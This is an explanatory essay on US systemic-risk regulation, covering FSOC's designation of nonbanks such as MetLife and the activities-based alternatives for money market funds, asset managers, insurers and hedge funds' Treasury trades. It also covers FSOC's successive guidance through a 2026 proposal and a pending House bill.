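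Defenders of the Council think no one can estimate, even roughly, how likely a company is to fail. At the appeal hearing, the government argued that it could not assess this likelihood or the losses of the company's counterparties, and that no law required it to (Fortune, 2016). Few very large insurers have failed, so there is little data from which to calculate a rate, and each failed under different conditions. Credit rating agencies specialize in assessing the likelihood of default, yet they still gave AIG high ratings at the start of September 2008.

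Also, if the Council can designate a company only after finding that it is likely to fail, the Federal Reserve will take over supervision too late to do much good. Announcing the designation could even start the run that the Council fears. The Council said explicitly that designating MetLife was not a finding that the company was in distress or likely to be.

More than twenty academics, most of them law professors, supported the Council on appeal. MetLife (2016) listed them in its brief. They included the administrative law scholars Peter Strauss and Adrian Vermeule, and Daniel Schwarcz, who later defended designation in his article with Kress and McCoy. Lew, still Treasury Secretary, said that Collyer had imposed requirements Congress never enacted.

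A hypothetical example shows why both sides' arguments have merit. Suppose that designating an insurer costs $1 billion a year, that its distress would have a one-in-four chance of causing a crisis, and that the crisis would cost $2 trillion. The expected harm from distress is then $500 billion, so designation is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of distress by at least 0.2 percentage points. Nobody could detect a change that small from the historical record, so requiring proof of it would prevent almost every designation.

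But if the insurer's chance of distress is only one in a million each year, removing the risk completely would save an average of $500,000 a year, and spending $1 billion to do it would be absurd. A regulator that refuses to consider likelihood cannot tell these two cases apart.

A better requirement than a probability is an estimate of how large a shock would put a company in distress, as in the 12 percent calculation for MetLife. The Council could then compare that estimate with past shocks. This would exclude far-fetched cases without false precision, and it is close to the assessment of vulnerability that the Council promised in its 2012 guidance. It would also give a company a definite figure to dispute or improve. But past shocks are a poor guide to a new kind of crisis, so the Council would still need some freedom to look beyond them.

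### The appeal

Three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard arguments in the appeal on October 24, 2016. MetLife said that the Council had decided the company was too big to fail before looking for a justification. It also repeated that an activities-based approach would be cheaper and better suited to insurance.

Donald Trump won the presidential election two weeks later. In April 2017 he ordered the Treasury to review how the Council designated firms, and MetLife asked the appeals court to wait for the result. The Treasury's report that November favored regulating activities before designating companies. The court dismissed the appeal on January 23, 2018, at the joint request of the two sides.

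In August 2017, the appeals court reversed Collyer on one question, unrelated to whether MetLife should be designated. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had asked her to unseal the rest of the briefs and supporting documents. Collyer had refused because the Dodd-Frank Act protects information that companies give the Council. The appeals court held that the Act did not settle the matter and told her to weigh the public's right to see court records against the reasons for secrecy.

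So no higher court has ruled on her reasoning about vulnerability, exposures or cost. A district court's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, so another judge could read the Act differently. But the Act lets any designated company sue in Washington instead of its home district, and a company that sues there can now cite her opinion in its favor.

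## Money market funds, asset managers and insurers: rules for the activity

Money market funds have been the longest trial of the activities-based approach. The funds invest in short-term debt such as Treasury bills, repo and commercial paper, and companies and households keep spare cash in them much as they would in a bank. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, let them round their share price to the nearest cent, so a fund whose assets were worth slightly less than $1 a share could still redeem shares at $1. If the gap grew beyond half a cent, the fund might have to "break the buck", or reprice its shares below $1.

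### The run of September 2008

The Reserve Primary Fund had $62 billion in assets, including $785 million of Lehman Brothers' debt. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and the next day the fund cut its share price to 97 cents. According to FSOC's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012), investors then withdrew more than $300 billion from prime funds, which lend to companies and banks, and even the safest companies could no longer sell commercial paper. The Treasury guaranteed more than $3 trillion of fund shares, and the Federal Reserve opened emergency lending programs to help stop the run.

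Lehman's debt made up only about 1.3 percent of the Reserve Primary Fund's assets. If every investor had stayed, a total loss on that debt would have left each share worth about 98.7 cents. But if half of them had first redeemed at $1 a share, the other half would have borne the whole loss, leaving their shares worth about 97.5 cents each. So investors in this fund and similar ones had a reason to redeem before the others did.

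Hundreds of funds shared this weakness, so stricter supervision of one fund would have done little. Designation could still have covered most of the market, because 20 sponsors ran funds holding 90 percent of the industry's assets in 2012.

### The Council's proposal and the SEC's 2014 rules

The SEC first responded in 2010 by requiring funds to keep at least 10 percent of their assets in a form they could turn into cash within a day and at least 30 percent in "weekly liquid assets", which they could mostly turn into cash within five business days. Funds kept the $1 price and still had no capital to absorb losses. In August 2012, SEC Chair Mary Schapiro gave up on further rules because most of the five commissioners would not support even asking for public comment on them.

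Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner then urged the Council to step in. In November 2012 it used section 120, its power to recommend rules to another agency, and proposed three options:

- **A floating price.** Shares would rise and fall with the market value of the fund's assets.
- **A small buffer and a holdback.** The fund would hold up to 1 percent of its assets to absorb losses. It would also delay paying out 3 percent of an investor's recent balance above $100,000 for 30 days, so someone with $1.1 million would wait for $30,000. If losses exceeded the buffer, the held-back money of investors who had recently left would absorb them first.
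- **A larger buffer.** The fund would hold 3 percent, possibly with other safeguards.

A 3 percent buffer would have absorbed the Reserve Primary Fund's entire Lehman loss, and a 1 percent buffer most of it.

The Council also mentioned that it could designate nonbanks if the SEC refused to act. It never finalized the recommendation, because it had promised to hold back if the SEC acted, and the SEC proposed its own rules in June 2013. The Council's pressure probably helped, but it is hard to know how much, because SEC economists had meanwhile finished a study that the reluctant commissioners had asked for.

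The SEC adopted its rules in July 2014, and Kress and colleagues judge them less aggressive than what the Council had proposed. Only institutional funds that invested beyond government debt had to float their price. The SEC's *Statement on the Adoption of Money Market Fund Reforms* describes the other main change. If a fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30 percent, its board could charge departing investors a fee of up to 2 percent or impose a "gate" that stopped withdrawals for up to ten business days.

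These changes took effect in October 2016, eight years after the run. Designation hardly produced new standards any faster. The Federal Reserve finished them for GE Capital in 2015 and never finished them for the insurers. Around the 2016 deadline, investors moved roughly $1 trillion from prime funds into government funds, which could keep the $1 price. That move may have been the reform's largest benefit, because it left much less money in the funds most exposed to runs.

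### March 2020

When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, investors rushed to withdraw money from prime funds again. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, found that investors withdrew about $100 billion in two weeks from institutional prime funds open to the public. The dollar amount was smaller than in 2008, but it was 30 percent of those funds' assets. On March 18 the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend to banks that bought assets from the funds, and this lending peaked at around $50 billion. The rescue was the second of its kind in 12 years, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC overhauls money-market fund rules to thwart rapid outflows*.

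The 2014 rules may have made this run worse. Suppose a $10 billion fund holds $3.4 billion, or 34 percent, in weekly liquid assets and uses them to pay departing investors. After withdrawals of about $570 million, weekly liquid assets are down to 30 percent of the fund, and the board may suspend withdrawals. A company that needs its money for payroll cannot risk losing access to it for two weeks, so it leaves while the figure is still 33 or 32 percent. Its withdrawal brings the fund closer to the threshold and gives the next investor a stronger reason to leave.

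The threshold also appeared to have changed fund managers' willingness to use their liquid assets to pay investors, the SEC wrote in a passage reprinted by Crane Data, which tracks the industry. A manager who wants to stay above 30 percent has to sell longer-term debt instead. In March 2020 that meant selling into a falling market, which the liquid assets were supposed to prevent.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) notes that both the SEC and the President's Working Group thought fear of fees or gates had probably added to the withdrawals. Economists also found larger outflows at funds closer to the threshold for imposing them. But a fund near the threshold has less cash, which is a reason to leave it even without a gate, and investors had run in 2008, when there was no such threshold. The gates therefore seem to have sped up the run rather than been its main cause. The floating price,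 the Council's first option, did not prevent the run either.

The SEC had heard about this danger before it adopted the 2014 rules. In its 2012 proposal, the Council had asked anyone who favored fees or gates to address the concern that these measures could make runs across the industry more likely. Commissioner Kara Stein voted against the rules partly for that reason. But under section 120, the agency in charge designs the rule, so the Council had no power to remove the gates.

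The SEC proposed to undo the link in December 2021 and did so in July 2023, by three votes to two.

| | 2010 rules | 2014 rules | 2023 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum daily liquid assets | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Minimum weekly liquid assets | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Share price of institutional prime funds | $1 | Floating | Floating |
| Limits on withdrawals | Board could halt them to close a failing fund | Fee or gate possible below 30% weekly liquid assets | No temporary gates; institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must charge a fee when a day's net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets |

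The new minimums appear in *History of the Money Market Fund Rule*, published by the Investment Company Institute, the mutual fund industry's trade association. The SEC had also proposed swing pricing, under which a fund lowers its share price on days of heavy withdrawals so that departing investors pay for the asset sales they cause. InvestmentNews reports that the SEC dropped the proposal after fierce industry opposition. The mandatory fee serves a similar purpose.

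Liquid assets help a fund pay investors who withdraw, but Sullivan & Cromwell point out that they are not a capital buffer. Two of the Council's three options in 2012 included such a buffer, and the SEC has never required one.

### Asset managers

The Council also considered designating large asset managers. At its request, the Office of Financial Research published a study in September 2013 of the industry, which then managed about $53 trillion in the United States. The office warned that managers might crowd into the same assets, that withdrawals could force funds to sell quickly, and that some funds relied heavily on borrowing. The industry criticized the study's data and reasoning, and the SEC took the unusual step of inviting public comments on another agency's study.

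Asset managers argue that they are only agents, because clients bear the losses on their own investments. In a May 2026 letter to the Council, the Investment Company Institute added that clients can easily switch managers and that bank-style capital rules would raise costs for ordinary investors without making anyone safer. The Dodd-Frank Act supports part of this argument, since it requires the Council to consider the extent to which a company manages assets rather than owns them.

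This is a good answer to concerns about the exposure channel but a weaker one to concerns about asset liquidation. A bond fund may promise its investors cash within a day or so while holding bonds that take much longer to sell at a fair price. If many investors leave at once, the fund has to sell in a hurry. That danger comes from the fund's terms and would remain under a different manager, so a rule for the product addresses it better than designating the manager.

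In July 2014 the Council told its staff to focus on products and activities across the whole industry. The main results came from the SEC. In 2016 it barred mutual funds from buying more hard-to-sell assets once these exceed 15 percent of the fund, and in 2020 it limited the risk funds could take through derivatives.

The Institute's letter quotes four former officials who took part in the Council's work: Geithner, Jacob Lew, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen. In 2019 they wrote that activity-based rules "will often be the best choice" and had been for several asset-management activities. But they wrote this to oppose the Council's plan to make designation a last resort. Because they wanted to keep both powers, their statement is weak support for relying on activity-based rules alone.

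International regulators came closer to using size. In March 2015, the FSB and the international body of securities regulators suggested thresholds for deciding which funds and managers to examine as possible global threats. One option for ordinary funds combined $30 billion in net assets with heavy borrowing, while another used $200 billion in gross assets alone. One option for managers was $1 trillion under management. The tests based only on size would have caught giant index funds that borrow almost nothing, along with the companies that run them. That July, the FSB shelved the thresholds until it had finished studying the industry's activities, and in 2017 it issued recommendations on those activities instead.

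The argument about agents is much less convincing for funds that borrow heavily. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, had borrowed more than $25 for every dollar of its own when it nearly collapsed in 1998. Its losses threatened the banks that had lent to it and traded with it, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought 14 of them together to put in $3.6 billion.

### Insurers abroad

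The FSB had meanwhile started a list of global systemically important insurers. The first version, in July 2013, had nine names, including AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife. The Council did not designate MetLife until 17 months later. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors scored the candidates much as the Basel Committee scores banks, but it gave size a weight of only 5 percent and business outside traditional insurance, such as AIG's credit default swaps, a weight of 45 percent. In tests by Irresberger and colleagues, size was still the only useful predictor of regulators' choices.

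Insurers on the list were supposed to plan for their own failure and, from 2019, to hold extra capital. The association postponed the capital requirement, which never took effect. Kress and colleagues report that in 2017 the FSB stopped updating the list, saying that work on an activities-based approach might significantly affect it.

The association adopted its replacement, called the holistic framework, in November 2019. It has three main parts:

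- Supervisors apply standards on matters such as liquidity planning and exposure to trading partners across the insurance sector, with stricter versions where the risk is greater.
- The association collects data every year from the sector and from about 60 of the largest international insurance groups, and discusses any build-up of risk.
- Supervisors must have the power to step in if they find a problem.

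The FSB suspended the list while it watched how the framework worked, then ended it in December 2022.

Unlike the list, the framework can catch a risky practice that has spread through dozens of medium-sized insurers. But it applies to a type of company rather than an activity, so it does not cover a bank or hedge fund that does the same business. It also provides for close supervision of individual large insurers. When the FSB ended its list, it said it would instead publish the names of insurers that national authorities require to plan for an orderly failure.

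The end of the list is weak evidence that naming insurers failed, because the list's main requirement never took effect. The replacement has a similar limitation. The association cannot compel anyone to follow its standards, and in the United States the states have the authority to adopt most of them.

### Hedge funds' Treasury trades

The most important current test of an activity rule involves the market for US government debt. In the basis trade, a hedge fund buys Treasury securities and sells futures on matching ones to profit from a small difference in price. If the fund buys $100 million of Treasuries with $2 million of its own money and $98 million borrowed through repo, a price gap of 0.1 percent earns it $100,000 before costs, or 5 percent of its own money.

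The same borrowing makes the trade fragile. If lenders require the fund to cover 4 percent of the position with its own money instead of 2 percent, the fund must find another $2 million or sell half its Treasuries. It may also need cash for losses on the futures before it can collect the matching gain on the bonds. In March 2020 many funds unwound these trades at once. Mutual funds and foreign holders were also selling heavily, and the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks to calm the market.

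Hedge funds held a record 7 percent of the roughly $30 trillion Treasury market, or about $2 trillion, at the end of 2025, according to *Bank of England's Breeden Warned Hedge Funds' Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026). The same article reports that the International Monetary Fund warned in October 2026 that borrowing and crowded trades could force hedge funds to sell together. Designating one or two large funds would leave much of that problem in place.

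In December 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring clearinghouse members to clear most of their trades in Treasuries and in repo backed by Treasuries. A clearinghouse stands between the two sides of a trade, collects collateral from its members and takes over if one defaults. The members are mainly large banks and dealers. Hedge funds borrow from them, so the SEC can affect the terms of that borrowing without regulating the funds. An earlier Office of Financial Research pilot found that lenders asked for no extra collateral in about three quarters of the uncleared Treasury repo it sampled.

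The mandate is not yet in force. The SEC's *Treasury Clearing Implementation* page lists deadlines of December 31, 2026 for purchases and sales and June 30, 2027 for repo, both a year later than the original dates. If the repo deadline holds, the repo rule will start more than seven years after the turmoil of March 2020.

The SEC has also been adding exemptions. One from 2026 covers certain trades that private funds clear through their own subsidiaries. On October 30 the SEC excluded some foreign trades and some trades between affiliated companies, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026). The foreign trades are capped, according to Gayed (2026) in *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit*, an investment newsletter. From mid-2027 they must stay below 25 percent of a firm's cleared repo and exempt trades combined, and the limit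 falls in steps to 10 percent after June 2030. A firm that clears $90 billion could thus leave nearly $30 billion uncleared at first but less than $10 billion later, and a firm that clears more may leave more uncleared. Firms with less than $5 billion of such trades are exempt whatever their percentage, so this activity rule also includes a small size threshold.

Much of the market will remain uncleared. Gayed cites Office of Financial Research estimates that uncleared repo between individual firms averages $4.93 trillion a day and that the mandate could bring about $1.5 trillion of it into clearing. Much of the rest uses other collateral or takes place between affiliates. The Office's previous estimate, in May 2024, was $2.3 trillion, less than half the new one. So when the SEC wrote its rule, regulators had only a poor idea of how large the activity was.

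Funds can also change their trades. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds shift into riskier swap spread trades* (2026) reports that hedge funds are moving money from the basis trade into trades that pair Treasuries with interest-rate swaps instead of futures. The mandate may handle this shift better than a rule for the basis trade would, because it covers the repo borrowing that can fund either trade.

Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearinghouses, so the activity rule depends on strict supervision of a few very important firms. The Council has designated eight payment, clearing and settlement firms as systemically important under a separate part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Council reviewed them in May, at the meeting where staff discussed the effects of the clearing mandate (Mondo Visione, *Readout*, 2026).

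### Products and borrowing that no agency covers

No US agency limits how much a hedge fund can borrow in total. The SEC collects data from hedge fund managers, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees the futures market, and bank regulators supervise many of the lenders. In February 2024 the SEC issued a rule requiring some funds that trade heavily in Treasuries to register as dealers, which would have brought many of them under capital rules. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that November, ruling that it exceeded the SEC's authority. The Council could recommend limits on borrowing, but no single agency could apply them to a fund's whole business.

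Strict rules for one product can also push money into another. In 2012 the Council warned that its money market reforms might increase demand for private funds with similar risks and lighter rules. It did not mention stablecoins, which are digital tokens that companies back with assets such as Treasury bills and promise to redeem for a fixed amount, usually $1. A holder who doubts the backing has the same reason to cash out before others as an investor in the Reserve Primary Fund had.

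For years no federal agency had clear authority over stablecoin issuers, so the Council had no agency to send a section 120 recommendation to. The President's Working Group asked Congress for a law in November 2021, and the Council repeated the request in its annual reports. Congress passed one, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. The agencies were still implementing it when the Council discussed stablecoins in May 2026.

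## The Council's guidance of 2019, 2023 and 2026

Congress left much of the procedure for designation to the Council, which describes it in interpretive guidance. The Council replaced its 2012 guidance in December 2019, under Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, and replaced the 2019 version in November 2023, under Janet Yellen. In March 2026, under Scott Bessent, it proposed guidance that would restore most of what the 2023 version removed.

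| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the Council try activities first? | Yes. It designates a firm only if regulators cannot or do not deal with the risk | No. It may start with any of its powers | Yes, as in 2019 |
| Cost-benefit analysis before designation | Yes | No | Yes, including effects on economic growth and "economic security" |
| Likelihood of the firm's distress | The Council assesses it | The Council does not assess it | The Council assesses it, but need not find distress reasonably likely |
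| Meaning of "threat to financial stability" | An impairment that would do "severe damage" to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the system's ability to support economic activity | "Severe damage" again |
| Chance to cure the problem first | The Council tells the firm its concerns early | The same, but the Council gives no advice and does not wait for promised changes | The Council identifies possible steps and generally expects a cure within 180 days |

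The 2023 definition of a threat comes from a companion document, the Analytic Framework, which the Council would rescind if it adopted the 2026 proposal.

All three versions of the guidance have two stages of review. In the first, staff work mainly from public information and information that other regulators already hold. In the second, they also collect information from the firm itself. If another nonbank acquires most of a designated firm's assets or liabilities, the designation applies to that nonbank too.

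### The end of the size thresholds

In 2019 FSOC abolished the first stage of its 2012 guidance, which screened firms against numerical thresholds, including $50 billion in assets. It said the thresholds had confused firms and the public, and that screening firms did not fit an approach that starts with activities. It also dropped the six categories it had used to analyze firms, such as size and leverage, because they had complicated its reviews without guiding them.

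The Financial Stability Oversight Council under Yellen was much more open to designation, but it declined some commenters' requests to restore the numerical thresholds. It argued in 2023 that nonbanks differ too much from one another for a single set of numbers, and that fixed numbers go out of date as businesses change. The 2026 proposal has no numerical thresholds either. Since the 2019 guidance took effect, no dollar amount has automatically triggered even an initial review of a nonbank.

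Firms lost some predictability as a result. Under the 2012 guidance, a finance company with $40 billion in assets could assume that the Council would probably leave it alone. Under the 2023 guidance, staff committees watch the markets and report risks to a committee of senior officials, and the Council may then review the firms involved. A company can't tell from its own balance sheet whether it is one of those firms. The thresholds measured risk badly, as IndyMac's case shows, but most firms could use them to judge how likely a review was.

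### Which power comes first

Under the 2019 guidance, the Council would look for risky products and practices across the financial system and work with existing regulators to address them. It expected to consider designation only rarely, for example when no regulator had authority over a company's dangerous business. Stablecoin issuers arguably fitted that description before 2025.

The 2026 proposal, published in the Federal Register, follows the same order. The Council would first ask what could trigger a risk, how it would spread, how it would affect the financial system, and whether the damage would reach the wider economy. For the hedge funds' basis trade, the Council could trace how forced sales of Treasuries might overwhelm dealers and raise borrowing costs for companies and households, without singling out a fund.

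In 2023 the Financial Stability Oversight Council objected that the Dodd-Frank Act does not rank the Council's powers, and that waiting for other regulators would slow its response to a dangerous firm. It noted an estimate by two of its former chairs and two former Federal Reserve chairs, including Yellen, that designating a firm under the 2019 guidance would take six years or more.

The process need not take six years. Under both the 2019 guidance and the 2026 proposal, the Council may turn to designation if regulators have failed to deal with a risk, and neither sets a minimum wait. The 2026 proposal also preserves the Council's emergency power under the Act to skip the usual notice and hearing. But a firm fighting designation could argue in court that the Council had given up on the regulators too early. The Council's lawyers would have to take that argument seriously, because the Council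 lost the MetLife case partly for departing from its own guidance.

In its 2023 guidance, Yellen's Council gave its powers equal standing, although some commenters misread the guidance as putting designation first. The Council still expected to address most risks by working with existing regulators, so the dispute matters most in the fairly small number of cases where one firm looks dangerous and its regulators have not yet done enough about it.

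### Costs, benefits and the likelihood of distress

Section 113 does not mention cost-benefit analysis. The Council committed to doing it in 2019, three years after the court in MetLife faulted the Council for ignoring cost. It withdrew the commitment in 2023 because it thought financial crises were too unpredictable for the analysis to be useful. Any designation under the 2023 guidance was therefore open to the same objection that MetLife had won on.

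Under the 2026 proposal in the Federal Register, the main benefit the Council would weigh is a less likely or less severe crisis. The Council could estimate this benefit with measures such as SRISK, the amount of capital a firm would have to raise to keep functioning normally in a severe crisis. The costs include the firm's spending on compliance, capital and liquid assets, and any effect on the price and supply of credit.

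Those costs are hard to estimate because the Federal Reserve tailors its standards to a firm only after the Council has designated it. For a company whose business is mainly bank-like, the Council could use the standards for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets as a stand-in. The Council suggests no stand-in for insurers, which were three of the four companies it has designated.

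The Council might assess a firm's likelihood of distress with a "distance-to-default" measure, which compares the firm's financial cushion with the usual swings in the value of its assets. A firm with assets worth $100 billion and debts of $90 billion has a $10 billion cushion. That cushion can absorb two typical yearly moves in the value of its assets if a typical move is $5 billion, but only one if it is $10 billion. Such measures rely heavily on recent market prices, which were calm in 2006, so they can make firms look safest while trouble is building.

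Yellen's Council worried that a finding about a firm's likelihood of distress could start a run on the firm. The 2026 proposal partly addresses this. The Council would keep the firm's name confidential until the final decision, unless the firm itself disclosed the review. It also would not try to show that distress was reasonably likely, and would use its assessment of that likelihood only to judge how much good designation might do. Limiting the assessment in this way is sensible, but it weakens the cost-benefit test, because the value of preventing a failure depends on how likely the failure is.

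### "Severe damage" or "substantially impair"

In 2012 the Financial Stability Oversight Council defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment severe enough to do "significant damage" to the economy. It raised the standard to "severe damage" in 2019. In 2023 the Council called the 2019 definition too restrictive and lowered the standard to "substantially impair". It argued that people may not know how severe a crisis will be until it is too late to prevent it.

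Some commenters in 2023 also objected that the 2019 wording required proof that the economy "would" suffer severe damage, while the Act asks whether a firm "could" pose a threat. That reading goes too far, because the 2019 definition covered the threat of an impairment, and "would" described how bad the impairment had to be, not how certain it had to be.

None of the definitions includes a number. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, a 1 percent loss of output is about $300 billion. A reasonable official could call that loss significant, severe or both. The change in adjective matters mainly because it shows how much evidence the Council expects of itself, and because a court could hold the Council to the higher standard.

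The 2026 proposal also has a gap between its two thresholds. The Council would treat something as a "risk" if it could do significant damage, but would designate a firm only over a "threat" of severe damage, because, it explains, the Act uses the two words in different sections. If regulators ignored a risk that could do significant but not severe damage, the Council could not respond by designating a firm. It could still make recommendations under section 120, which the agencies may decline to follow.

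### What the 2026 proposal adds

The 2026 proposal would give firms a new chance to fix a problem at the end of the first stage of review. In 2019 the Council described an "off-ramp" in which it would tell a firm about its concerns early, so that the firm could address them and avoid designation. In 2023 Yellen's Council kept the early discussions but did not expect to advise firms on what to do, or to hold off on designation because a firm had promised changes it had not completed. Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would itself identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to address a material risk within 180 days.

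This could save a cooperative firm a good deal of money and reduce the risk sooner than designation would. However, the 180 days are subject to any administrative procedures that the remedy requires, which could take years if the remedy is a new agency rule. Large changes at a firm can also take longer than six months. GE Capital was eager to finish, but it still needed more than a year after announcing its sales to win release. The Council concedes in the Federal Register that the new step could raise costs if a firm carries out only part of the remedy or finishes late.

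Another addition is a written request to an agency, in which the Council would describe a risk and ask the agency to reply by a set date with its planned actions, their expected effects and a timetable. This would be quicker than a section 120 recommendation, for which the Council must first invite public comment. It would also be weaker, because the Act obliges an agency to answer a section 120 recommendation but not the new request. Its main use may be to create a record of who knew about a risk and when. Such a record would have been useful in the case of AIG, although a request cannot give an agency powers that it lacks.

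The most unusual change is that the Council would consider whether financial regulation imposes "undue burdens" that hold back economic growth and so endanger stability. It would also consider economic security, by which it means the country's ability to preserve its fiscal capacity, productive dynamism, and access to critical resources and markets.

Slow growth can contribute to financial instability, because borrowers default more often in a weak economy and lenders become more fragile. But growth can also come from a credit boom that ends in a crisis, as it did before 2008. An ordinary compliance burden also seems unlikely to disrupt markets badly enough to meet the Council's own definition of a risk. The Council would already weigh slower growth against the benefits of designation in its cost-benefit analysis, so listing it as a source of instability as well could count the same cost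 twice.

The Council would also revise its list of vulnerabilities, the features of the financial system that can make a shock worse. The new list has seven:

- leverage
- liquidity risk and maturity mismatch
- asset valuations
- interconnections
- operational risks
- concentration
- impediments to economic growth and economic security

Asset valuations and the growth item are new. The Council dropped "destabilizing activities", which was on the 2023 list, because it now considers the item poorly defined and circular. The criticism is fair, since calling an activity destabilizing assumes what the Council is supposed to find out. But the growth item has a similar fault. The Council explains it by saying that developments harmful to growth or economic security "could undermine financial stability", which gives an analyst little to measure.

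The proposal lists four transmission channels. Three are familiar, and the fourth is contagion, in which investors flee firms only because they resemble one in trouble. Officials feared this after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Contagion is a good reason for the Council to look beyond individual firms, because trouble at a firm with modest debts to others can still frighten its competitors' customers.

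### The proposal and the bill in late 2026

The comment period ended on May 14, 2026, and in July the Council was still working to finalize the guidance. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), the published account of the Council's September 29 meeting, includes no vote on the guidance. The Council appears not to have issued a final version by early December, which would leave the 2023 guidance in force. This makes little practical difference for now, because Bessent can block any designation.

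The Council can also easily reverse its guidance. Since 2019 it has required itself to invite public comment before changing the guidance, but in 2019 and 2023 it went from proposal to final text in nine months or less. Only a statute would give firms more lasting protection.

The House of Representatives' *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (2026) would require the Council to consult a US nonbank and its main regulator before voting on the company's proposed designation. The Council would then have to find that other measures, including action by the Council or the regulator and a written plan that the company submits promptly, were impracticable or would not do enough. It could skip this step in an emergency.

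The bill is narrower than the 2026 proposal. It contains no cost-benefit test, no assessment of the likelihood of distress and no definition of a threat. The Council would not have to try the alternatives first, since it could conclude in advance that they would not work. But every designated company could challenge that conclusion in court, which would give it one more ground for a lawsuit.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on February 9, 2026. Its main backers are Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican. ThinkAdvisor (2026), a trade publication, wrote that the bill could help large life insurers avoid Federal Reserve supervision. In *U.S. Chamber Applauds House Passage of FSOC Improvement Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the bill would end "regulatory whiplash" and make designation a last resort.

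In the House debate, published by GovInfo, one supporter of the bill argued that the Council's members are political appointees who may find it hard to criticize fellow agencies or themselves. The worry is plausible, but it is an odd reason to support this bill, which would require the Council to find those agencies' measures insufficient before it could designate any company. If members are reluctant to criticize other agencies, they will also be reluctant to make that finding.

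The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee on February 11, according to The Lobby News' *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025*, and it does not appear to have moved since. Law360's *Blue Congress, Red Regulators* notes that Republican control of Congress is in its final stretch before Democrats take over. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its backers will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. They have a reasonable chance of doing so because the bill has support from both parties.

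### The case for starting with activities

Bessent's Council argues mainly that a firm deciding how much to borrow, or how quickly to let investors withdraw cash, has little reason to consider the harm its choices could do to others. If many firms make the same choice, a rule for all of them addresses the whole problem, whereas designating only the largest leaves the rest free to continue. A common rule also makes business less likely to move to a lightly regulated competitor.

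Fairness to competitors is also part of the case. If the Council designates only one of two firms that sell the same product, the other gains customers because its regulatory costs are lower. In 2019 an opponent of the new guidance replied that very large firms already have an unfair advantage, because lenders expect the government to rescue them and so charge them less. Both distortions can exist, and which is larger depends on the firm and on how strict its new standards are. There is little evidence for comparing them because the Federal Reserve never finished standards for the insurers.

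Supporters also think that existing regulators know their industries better than the Federal Reserve does. SEC Chair Paul Atkins and the Investment Company Institute both favor starting with activities. Both have an interest in the outcome, since the SEC would remain the main regulator of asset managers and the Institute's members would avoid a new regulator. The argument about expertise still has some support, because two firms under review had complained to GAO about the Council's analysts.

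### The case for keeping designation ready

Yellen's Council thought the right tool depends on the risk. A practice common across a market may call for an industry-wide rule. If the financial system depends on a few firms, or one firm's distress could damage it, action on those firms may work better and spare other firms the cost. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and its allies also want the Council to keep designation ready for use.

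Most objections to the 2019 guidance concerned what an activities-based approach leaves out. Critics told the Council that the approach could not address risks from a firm's overall borrowing or its particular mix of businesses, and that it would lack the capital and liquidity requirements and stress tests that the Federal Reserve can impose on a designated firm. The Council answered that it could treat borrowing as an activity, work with the relevant regulators, and still designate a firm if that failed. This answer is weak for hedge funds because no US agency can limit a fund's total borrowing.

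One critic argued that officials can identify dangerous firms in advance more easily than dangerous activities. AIG's case gives this some support. Before 2007 few people saw credit default swaps on mortgage securities as a threat to the whole system, but AIG's enormous size and its dealings with most large banks were obvious. A capital requirement helps absorb losses even when regulators can't predict their source, while a rule for an activity helps only if regulators have picked the right activity.

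Supporters also claim that designation deters risk-taking. If firms know that the Council can act quickly, some may avoid becoming dangerous. GE Capital's asset sales fit this account, although GE had other reasons to sell. Each step the Council adds before designation weakens the deterrent, because a firm can take risks now and expect not to face designation for years.

The main drawback of the 2026 proposal is that starting with activities and analyzing costs may delay the Council's response to a threat that designation would handle better. The Council acknowledges this in the Federal Register and judges the risk worth taking, but it does not estimate how long the delay might be.

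### Why each approach needs the other

Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz think policymakers in the United States and abroad have wrongly treated designation and activity rules as substitutes. In their view, the two deal with different dangers, and a country needs both.

Designation is meant to address the danger that one firm's failure will spread, which rules for separate activities can miss. Suppose a firm has $20 billion in cash. In a bad week its securities lending could require $10 billion, its swaps $8 billion and its maturing commercial paper $9 billion. If each business has its own regulator, who checks only that business's demands, all three regulators will conclude that the firm has enough cash. But the demands total $27 billion, so the firm would run out of money if they all came in the same week.

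Activity rules address the risk that many firms will get into trouble together. For example, 50 funds might each hold $4 billion of the same type of bond. None would be large enough to concern a regulator looking for dangerous firms, but together they would hold $200 billion of the bonds. If frightened investors forced each fund to sell a quarter of its holdings, $50 billion of bonds would reach the market at once. Supervising two of the funds would leave 96 percent of the bonds in unsupervised funds.

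The three scholars think activity rules cannot play their part in the US without significant changes to the system, because financial regulation there is so fragmented. They also argue that adding burdensome procedures to designation would have much the same effect as repealing it.

The economists Claudio Borio, Stijn Claessens and Nikola Tarashev reached a similar view in 2022, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They distinguished rules that limit an activity on its own from rules that limit the combination of activities inside a firm. If the aim is to keep a firm from failing, the rule has to apply to the whole firm, because losses in any of its businesses reduce the same equity and demands for cash from any of them drain the same reserves.

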